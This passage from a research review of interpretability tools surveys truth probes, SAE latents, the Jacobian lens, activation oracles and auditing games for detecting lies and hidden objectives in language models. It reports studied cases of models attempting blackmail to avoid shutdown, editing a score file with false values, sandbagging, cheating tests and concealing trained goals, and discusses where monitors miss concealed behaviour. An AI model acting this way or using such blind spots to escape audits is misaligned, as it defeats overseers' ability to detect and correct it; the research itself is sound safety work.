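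All three outcomes occur in Llama models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third. Bürger and colleagues had studied that layer in an earlier Llama model of the same size and found that the affirmative direction failed to separate true negated statements from false ones. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

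With training examples of both kinds, an analyst can estimate the two directions separately and use t_G to tell whether a statement is true. A classifier that Bürger and colleagues built this way was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more realistic lies. So t_G is enough to tell whether a statement is true, but the analyst has to account for the other direction to find it.

Falsehood may also need a direction of its own. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate directions for "is true" and "is false" and found that they were not opposites and spanned close to two full dimensions. A statement can therefore score low on "true" without scoring high on "false", which a single coordinate cannot express. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) is weaker evidence. In a small Qwen model, an axis found without training had an AUROC of 0.94 and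 a linear probe reached 0.99, but the probe is also a single direction, so the gap shows only that the first axis was not the best choice.

Separating truth from polarity did not solve the problem of false denials. One probe that Moustafa and colleagues tested projects activations onto a truth direction and a polarity direction before classifying them, and it scored 0.14 and 0.15 on that dataset.

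### When the wording gives the answer away

Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way from a direct fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the probe may be picking up whether a response contains a denial. On Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies in the dataset deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest responses. A detector that checks only for a denial has an AUROC of 0.916, which would become 0.084 if its sign were flipped.

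A probe could therefore score very high or very low here just by distinguishing "I do not know" from "I know". This may be why the benchmark's recipe scored 0.11 at layer 20 and 0.94 at layer 40. This difference in wording also makes within-dataset results hard to interpret. A probe trained and tested on Llama's responses in this dataset reached 0.949, only slightly above the score from checking for a denial. Wording may explain less of the reversal on Mistral, whose data include 1,020 honest denials.

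To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The layer 40 probe's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.78, which is not far above what random directions can reach, since 2.5% of them scored above 0.73. Many directions pick up some difference between the lies and the honest responses because the two groups answer different questions.

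The researchers then built a direction from two sets of questions followed by the same denials. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote 60 questions that Llama could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gives a "knowledge direction", which the researchers found without using any lies that a model had told. On the identical responses, it scored 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral, both above nearly all random directions. The result was marginal on Qwen2.5-72B and no better than random directions on Gemma-3-27B, where only 34 lies were available.

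This fits the idea that the direction tracks whether the model knows the answer, but does not prove it, because the unanswerable questions differ from those behind the honest denials, which have answers that the model does not know. Outside the controlled test, the direction also depended on wording. Removing the component that tracks denials lowered the direction's AUROC on the full Llama dataset from 0.87 to 0.35.

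### Is there a direction for every kind of lie?

Two kinds of lie may share a direction even if probes transfer poorly between them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other types, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science question because a user who claims expertise prefers another.

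The probes also failed on a dataset where the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements go against what the user expects. These true statements are labeled as lies, which is debatable. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths and falsehoods.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so there is a direction that works across all these kinds of lie. Training on one kind does not reliably find it. After removing several general directions from the activations, the researchers could still train probes that worked on one kind of lie and were near chance on the others. So a probe trained on one kind can mix general and specific directions, much as the affirmative probe mixed truth and polarity.

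To predict transfer, they compared a probe w_A with a probe w_B trained on the test domain, using

w_AᵀΣw_B / √((w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variance in transfer, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%, because cosine similarity also counts directions in which the activations hardly vary. But calculating it requires a good probe for the new kind of lie, so it cannot tell a developer in advance whether a monitor will catch a kind nobody has collected.

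Ordinary chat training seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on factual and similar truths scored 0.74 on these lies before chat training and 0.62 after. Steering a smaller Llama model along the general direction slightly worsened its preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the specific directions slightly improved it. A probe can therefore decode truth from a direction that the model does not itself use.

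More varied training data helps only if it varies in the right ways. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, the average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.73 after training on only one. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, however, the mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any dataset. At 20% depth, exaggerations worked best for the convincing game, fabrications for harm-pressure choice and omissions for the false denials. Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

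### Sparse latents do not change the outcome

If a deception signal overlaps with other features in the raw activations, an SAE might separate it. Moustafa and colleagues tested this at layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B by training probes on the raw activations and on 131,072 Gemma Scope latents, with the same examples for both. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes. The last two columns are upper bounds from the follow-up token, as before.

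| Dataset | Raw, other lies | SAE, other lies | Raw, same dataset | SAE, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE made little difference, and the training examples mattered more. Among probes reading the follow-up token, training on the same dataset instead of on other lies raised the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.46. The first two columns are weak evidence that the two bases are equally good, because most of the scores are near chance, which leaves little room for one basis to do worse than the other. The last two columns are more informative, and show that the SAE kept nearly all of the information a linear probe could use at the follow-up token.

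The test is also limited because Gemma-2-27B is not one of the four models that wrote the benchmark's responses, so it was presumably tested on another model's lies. Gemma might not share that model's beliefs, which may be one reason why even the upper bounds were lower than on Mistral.

### Latents labelled "deception"

These probes could combine any of the latents. An analyst without examples of lies would more likely search the labels for words such as "deception". DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tried this on models playing an adaptation of the party game Secret Hitler. The prompt gives the model a hidden role as leader of the Fascists and a prewritten transcript of five rounds. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know which side it is on, and it can win by lying. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

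In a Gemma Scope SAE, latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of these lies. Of the latents the researchers examined, only one, about secrecy, was reliably active. They also tried to steer Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents from a Goodfire SAE. Turning the deception latents all the way down or up did not stop the model from lying about its side, although turning down a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

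The labels may be at fault, as with the mislabelled latents in the previous section. A latent might be labelled "deception" because it activates on texts about betrayal. Such texts are quite different from a model falsely claiming "I am a Liberal", so the latent could deserve its label and still be inactive when the model lies. Alternatively, the dictionary may have no latent, or usable combination of latents, that tracks lying.

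Three exceptions in the steering experiments suggest that the labels were at least part of the problem:

- Turning up a latent labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions, although nothing in the label refers to honesty.
- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest.
- Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented lying, but it also made the output much less coherent.

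Some latents in the dictionary could therefore change whether the model lied, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones.

In a second task, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and looked at all the latents together. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading, and the latents clearly separated answers in which the model made the trade from answers in which it refused. They call these deceptive and compliant responses, but a model can trade illegally without lying about it. The latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", which suggests that they tracked the content of the answers. The result shows that latents can distinguish trading from refusing without the use of labels, but not whether they can detect a lie.

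The game results are also preliminary. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the researchers lost some of their records when a platform closed. The prompt encouraged lying by telling the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so the results are weak evidence of how often models would lie on their own. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that the latents involved in lying may be needed to play the game at all. If so, suppressing those latents may have caused the incoherent outputs, even if they were the right ones to target.

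A probe trained on all the SAE latents, using honest and dishonest answers from the same game, could show whether the SAE lost the information about deception or only the labels failed to identify it. If the probe detected lies in new games about as well as a probe on the raw activations, the information would still be in the latents, and only the labels would have failed. A much worse result would mean that the SAE had lost information. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not run this test, so their results are evidence against searching for deception by label but cannot show that the SAEs lost the information.

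## The Jacobian lens and activation oracles: reading activations in words

In the previous section, the latents labelled "deception" stayed inactive during most lies, possibly because their labels were wrong. Some methods need no separate labels because they describe activations directly in words. A *lens* scores an activation against every token in the model's vocabulary. An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about an activation in ordinary sentences.

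### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest lens is the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. It takes the model's output matrix W, which normally converts the last activation into token scores (logits), and applies it to an activation h from a middle layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is a rescaling that the model applies before W, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The few most probable tokens serve as a description of the activation. This works only if the middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, which is roughly true in late layers but not in early ones.

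Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July, correct for the difference in coordinates. They use a *Jacobian*, a matrix that gives the change in each number of the final activation when each number of the middle activation changes slightly. They computed it on 1,000 pieces of text, for every token position t and every position t′ from t onwards, and took the average:

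J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(middle, t)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Each layer has its own J. Including later positions matters because a model may represent a word well before it could write that word.

In a small example, activations have two numbers and the vocabulary has two words. In the last layer, the first number is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "eight". But in the middle layer, the second number represents spiders. Raising that number by 1 always raises the final score for "spider" by 2. It also raises the final score for "eight" by 1 if the question is about legs, but lowers it by 1 if the question is about wings. The table shows the scores each matrix gives for the middle activation (0, 1), leaving out norm and softmax.

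| | Rows of the matrix | Score for "spider" | Score for "eight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (no correction) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Jacobian, question about legs | (0, 2), (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Jacobian, question about wings | (0, 2), (1, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| Average of the two Jacobians | (0, 2), (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The logit lens gives the wrong word. Averaging keeps the effect that both questions share and cancels the one that depends on the question.

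An older alternative, the tuned lens, fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output, which can hide the intermediate steps. For a question whose answer was the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, and the Jacobian lens recovered the most steps on every set.

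### A small part of the activation with large effects

The Jacobian lens assigns each token a direction at each layer. These directions form an overcomplete dictionary like an SAE's, except that the vocabulary determines its size and labels. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, some combination of the directions could reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore combine only a few directions at a time, usually up to 25, with positive weights. They call the set of activations these combinations can produce the *J-space*.

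This dictionary is very poor by the usual standard. Its best combinations never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. Its readings were meaningful only between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Earlier readings were mostly noise, and later ones mostly gave the next token.

But this small part has large effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained, swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller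 Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals, the intermediate concept, took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the "eight" direction, both swaps should work at the same layers.

The researchers also built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as expected on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept later layers from copying the change back into the J-space. The direction that determined the squaring network's output also explained little of the variance.

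Gurnee and colleagues argue that many parts of the model read from and write to these directions. They call the directions a workspace, a term from a theory of consciousness. In one test, they replaced "France" with "China" in the activations, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. They nearly always worked for countries and never for number words at normal strength. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for small numbers may not match the number tokens.

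### Unspoken reactions to tests and fraud

The lens can show reactions that the model does not express. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model writes anything, the lens readings include "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional".

To find out whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for about 30 such tokens, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The model then said in 3% of runs that the situation was a test, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, which it had never done before the removal. In most runs it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

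An outside researcher who reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request pointed out another possible explanation. Removing these directions may simply stop the model from writing words such as "test", and what it has written affects what it does next. The reviewer still expected some real effect, because in the original runs the model had not attempted blackmail even when it did not mention a test.

Other readings came from audits of newer models:

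- Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic and ignored them in its answer. At those results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken them for an attempt to manipulate it.
- Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

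The lens can also help label SAE latents. One latent was most active on technical prose, so an analyst might have labelled it "technical exposition". Passing its direction through the lens gave the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When the researchers suppressed this latent in the blackmail scenario, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

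The lens has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the activations just before a given word in many texts, and used the average to build a direction for the whole word. Swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. Swapping the directions for the names' first tokens could not do this. However, this version sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

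A list of words also does not show how the concepts relate. "Blackmail", "executive" and "assistant" could all appear whether the model was planning blackmail or had noticed someone else's plan. The researchers describe this lack of structure as a limitation, and add that they cannot make sense of some readings.

The model can also use a property that does not appear in the J-space, such as the character count it relies on to break lines. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke them in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readings. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

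A word that appears may still play no part in the current task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's example of an author who wrote in the passage's language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But with the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

A word's presence in the readings also doesn't show that the text has the property. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" became much more prominent in the readings, but the score of a probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space part removed, hardly changed. Conversely, sentences in the past tense raised the score of a tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the list of tokens.

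A concept appeared almost as often when the prompt merely mentioned it as when the prompt told the model to concentrate on it. A monitor that looks for "fraud" could therefore raise an alarm just because a user mentioned fraud.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as one auditing tool among several and do not claim it would reveal every dangerous plan. They warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as line breaking does.

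### Tests by outsiders

One attempt to use the Jacobian lens on other models failed. An amateur researcher tested it on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) by checking how highly it ranked the token the model would produce next. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and the two were practically tied at the remaining layer. Using five times as much text to compute J did not help.

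This is consistent with the original paper, whose appendix reports that the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Claude. The researchers consider this an advantage because they want to see intermediate steps rather than the output. The GPT-2 test did not look for intermediate steps or try any swaps.

The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens one to five positions ahead. This result is harder to dismiss because the lens takes later positions into account. But the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have the same kind of J-space.

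The invited reviewer's team had more success with Qwen 3.6 27B, where they reproduced several of the paper's findings using only 25 pieces of text. They also found that on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that looks like prose, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Steering against these tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out what kind of text it was reading. Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, so this preliminary result suggests that what a lens can show depends on the model's vocabulary.

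The reviewer found the swaps of intermediate concepts convincing and considered the lens about as useful as SAEs and easier to train. The reviewer also thought the lens was better for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour than for confirming them, because it will miss some concepts and show others that are not there.

### Asking a model about activations

An activation oracle can answer in phrases and describe relations, so it does not need a single token for each concept. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several language models to take activations as input alongside text. The prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. After the second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

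h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The rescaling lets the oracle handle activations from different layers, but it also removes any information in the length of v.

The training set had about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about another conversation's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text (for example, whether a review was positive), and predicting the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. All the activations came from the original model.

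The researchers then applied the oracles, without further training, to models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. They took activations from prompts where the models were asked for the secret and gave harmless answers.

- In the Taboo test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.
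- Another model followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified these 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method.
- In the third test, models behaved as if they knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. The oracle again did better than the earlier interpretability methods.

On two of the three tests, the oracle also matched or beat the best method that used only the model's text, which had the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is". But it missed about four in five of the Taboo words. An oracle can also give an answer that has no basis in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues describe this risk as a drawback of all methods that produce free text.

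### An oracle that cannot read its own word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the activations of the model under investigation can make the oracle worse. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), and then trained an oracle on each version's activations, using the same training questions for every oracle. The table shows how often each kind of oracle recovered the word from models that would give hints and had been trained only on the word game.

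| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

These rates are much higher than the 21% in the earlier Taboo test, but the models and prompts were different, and some of the activations came from answers where the model gave hints. For models trained to refuse instead of hint, all the oracles did worse and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

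The failure was specific to the word. When one model kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

A linear probe on the oracle's late-layer activations identified the secret word far more often than the one time in five expected by chance, which suggests that the information still reached the oracle. This is not conclusive, because the probe might partly be detecting which model the activations came from, a weakness that Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge in similar probes on the secret-keeping models. They also undid the oracle's training in a few layers at a time. Undoing it in layers 18 to 23, about halfway through the network, restored the word's probability most. So the training seems to have changed how the oracle turned the information into an answer,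 without removing the information.

The researchers do not establish why this happens. One plausible reason is that the secret word affected every activation in the oracle's training set but was never the answer to a training question. If so, training would not have penalized the oracle for ignoring the word, and ignoring it might have made the oracle's other answers more accurate.

The immediate remedy is to train the oracle on the original model, as Karvonen and colleagues did. But that may not help if the original model already has a concealed goal, because the goal could then be present throughout the oracle's training. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this, and their evidence comes from one model and five words.

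### Blind spots that nobody can list

An analyst can easily check whether the Jacobian lens has a direction for "blackmail", because its vocabulary is a finite list. An SAE is harder to check, but an analyst can go through its latents and measure its reconstruction error. An oracle has no list of concepts to search and no reconstruction error to measure. It answers any question fluently, and the oracles in Bersia and Gaintseva's study were often confident even when they gave the wrong word. To find a blind spot, an analyst has to test the oracle on activations already known to contain the concept, which is possible for five chosen words but not for a goal nobody has thought of.

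The causes can also differ, since SAEs tend to miss rare features, while these oracles failed on a concept present throughout their training. Oracles may miss rare concepts too. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) describes both SAEs and oracles as lossy databases that compress their training data and lose concepts poorly represented in it.

In their alternative, a language model searches 26 million stored activations for those most similar to the one under study, reads the texts they came from, and builds a direction for each candidate concept. This method identified more of the main concepts in a passage than either an SAE or an oracle, and was also better at uncovering secrets.

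This method also misses some properties, but the gaps are easier to find and correct. It did badly at first on summaries of US Congressional bills because the collection contained few legal texts, so the search returned nothing relevant. Adding a small set of legal documents fixed this, whereas an SAE or an oracle would have needed retraining.

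## Hidden objectives: what audits of altered models recover

To test whether auditors can find a hidden goal, researchers train one into a model without telling the auditors what it is. They can then check the auditors' conclusions against the goal they added. Researchers call a model with a deliberately added behaviour a *model organism*.

### The 2025 auditing game

SAEs did well in the best-known test of this kind. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue the objective of pleasing reward models and to conceal that objective. A *reward model* is a network that imitates human ratings, and developers use its scores to train chat models. It makes systematic mistakes, which a chat model can learn to exploit. For example, if a reward model overrated recipes containing chocolate, a chat model with this objective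 would add chocolate whether or not the user wanted any.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams identified the objective by inspecting which SAE latents were active. A linear probe could not have identified it, because the teams had no labelled examples of the objective.

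The game does not show how much the SAEs contributed, since the teams also used other techniques. It also involved only one model with one objective. People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, but AI agents can, so researchers can use them to run the same audit many times, with and without a particular tool. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described several such agents. One of them holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten behaviours implanted in test models.

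### 56 models and one investigator

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an agent to compare tools on a much larger set of models. They altered Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They added each behaviour in two ways:

- In *transcript distillation*, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
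- In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, it learned from 40,000 invented documents about a model called PRISM-4 that had the behaviour. The researchers then told the model that it was PRISM-4.

Many of the altered models revealed their added behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to hide it. They trained some only on answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and for others they also penalised answers that did. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of adding them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

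Concealment makes an audit much harder. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

*AuditBench* used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. It could always chat with the altered model, and in most runs it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

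With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were *black-box* tools, which do not read or change the model's activations:

| Tool added to chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Has the model continue plain text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Makes the model's answer begin with chosen words | 51.6% |

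These figures are for versions of the tools in which another language model generated up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the investigator had to write its own inputs, it did no better with the same three tools than with chat alone. It often didn't use the tools, and it ignored text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

*White-box* tools read or change activations. The researchers tested five, namely SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles, and two kinds of steering. The average effect of adding one depended on how they had trained the model:

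| How the model acquired the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Unrevealing answers only | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Unrevealing answers only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions also penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions also penalised | −3.8 points |

The average in the top row combines very different tools. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate in that group by 11 points, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed false leads. The other four tools must therefore have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and steering the models towards confessing were the strongest. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit in any of the four groups.

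### What the SAE tool could show

The poor result for SAEs could come from the dictionary or from the tool built around it. The dictionary was one that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model. To turn it into a tool, Sheshadri and colleagues did the following:

1. They gave the altered model 50 generic prompts, such as "If you were in debug mode, what would you reveal?", and recorded the activations at layer 50.
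2. At each token, they kept the 50 most active latents and their labels.
3. A language model removed latents whose labels described syntax or other low-level patterns.
4. A language model scored how well the remaining labels at each token fitted a common theme, and the researchers dropped tokens that scored below 0.4.

They chose the threshold of 0.4 using 12 of the altered models. The investigator received the resulting list but could not run the SAE on prompts of its own.

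The SAE tool helped with one behaviour: some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In the easiest group, the investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool's list contained latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and prefilling and text completion each succeeded in 15.

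In at least one case, the investigator was at fault. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test results. The SAE list for one such model included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was evidence of the cheating but took a good guess to interpret. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating.

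The prompts may have been too generic, because many of the behaviours appear only in a particular context. One set of models gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and no white-box tool helped the investigator find this. Questions about the model's goals may not activate anything related to such a behaviour, and then no dictionary could reveal it. But the activation oracles used activations from the same 50 prompts and did better than the SAEs, so the prompts cannot fully explain the SAEs' weaker results. The comparison is not exact, because the oracles used layer 40 instead of layer 50.

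The selection may have removed the useful latents. Keeping the most active latents favours those related to the prompt's obvious topic. The theme filter may also drop a token at which one unexpected latent is active among unrelated ones, although that latent could be the clue an auditor needs.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team led by the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) examined models trained to underperform deliberately on tests. Using Goodfire's SAEs for the same Llama model, the team found an example of the selection problem. In one of the trained models, a latent labelled as acknowledging possibly incorrect information was more active on the tests than in ordinary chat, but it was not among the most active latents. The team remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped its auditors, who had not used them. One reason for doubt was that the ordinary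 Llama model's most active latent on the tests concerned refusing unethical requests. Auditors could have mistaken its activity for a sign of deliberate underperformance.

The dictionary could not learn latents for the behaviours, because Goodfire trained it before they existed. If the new training used directions that the original model rarely used, much of the change would be left in the dictionary's reconstruction error. An old dictionary can still reveal a new behaviour made up of familiar concepts, as the scepticism about regulation shows. *AuditBench* does not establish whether the dictionary's age mattered for the other behaviours, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not compare probes on the raw activations with probes on the latents. The next section covers dictionaries trained on the original and altered models together, which avoid this problem.

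The *AuditBench* result is therefore stronger evidence about this tool than about SAEs in general. An auditor who could choose prompts and compare latents across them might do considerably better with the same dictionary.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

The large differences between groups in *AuditBench* suggest that a tool's score depends on how researchers made the model. But the groups may also have differed in how strongly they displayed the behaviours, and stronger behaviours are easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this difference. They made 61 models from two open models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about one billion parameters each. Each of the 61 had one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true (for example, that the butter should be frozen), favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

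The researchers trained each quirk into models using seven methods. Six altered a finished model, using documents, example answers, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, repeated one stage of OLMo's original training with less than 2.5% of the data changed or added, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else in that stage.

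They then adjusted the training until models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. The cake models gave false facts on roughly 30% of relevant prompts, the Italian food models showed their preference on about 12%, and the submarine models mentioned submarines on about 75%.

Even so, the tools' scores varied widely. No training method was consistently the easiest to audit, since the ranking changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. The more realistic method usually gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering. Retraining on the cake quirk with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation.

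The researchers also made 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. The teacher had the quirk, and the student started from the other base model. The table shows how often a language model could name the quirk from an activation oracle's descriptions. The oracle's input was the difference between the altered and original models' activations on unrelated prompts.

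| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, more realistic method only | 10.8% |
| From a teacher trained on example answers | 28.9% |
| From a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| From a finished model retrained on pairs of answers | 6.0% |

A tool could therefore look useful on one model and nearly useless on another that behaves almost identically. This makes it hard to predict how well any of these tools would work on a model whose unwanted behaviour arose by accident. All the models were small and had harmless quirks, and Szablewski and colleagues say that larger models with safety-relevant behaviours still need testing.

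### Too little signal from the SAEs

Szablewski and colleagues also tested an SAE but left it out of their main results because it gave too little signal. They used a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with 16,384 latents on 12 of the Gemma models. For each prompt, they selected up to 150 latents whose activation had increased most compared with the original model. A language model given a description of the quirk then judged whether each latent's label was relevant to it. This is easier than a real audit, where nobody knows what would be relevant.

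To estimate how many labels would seem relevant by chance, the researchers had the judge for one quirk score models that had a different quirk. On 50 prompts unrelated to the quirks, only one of the 12 models exceeded the resulting threshold of 5.7%, with 6.2% of its latents judged relevant.

The result for the submarine models changed when the prompts were about the military. All five scored above the noise level, even though the prompts did not mention submarines. On food prompts, only one of the seven Italian food models did so, and on only one of two measures. Someone could therefore use the dictionary to find the submarine quirk, but only if they already suspected it involved the military.

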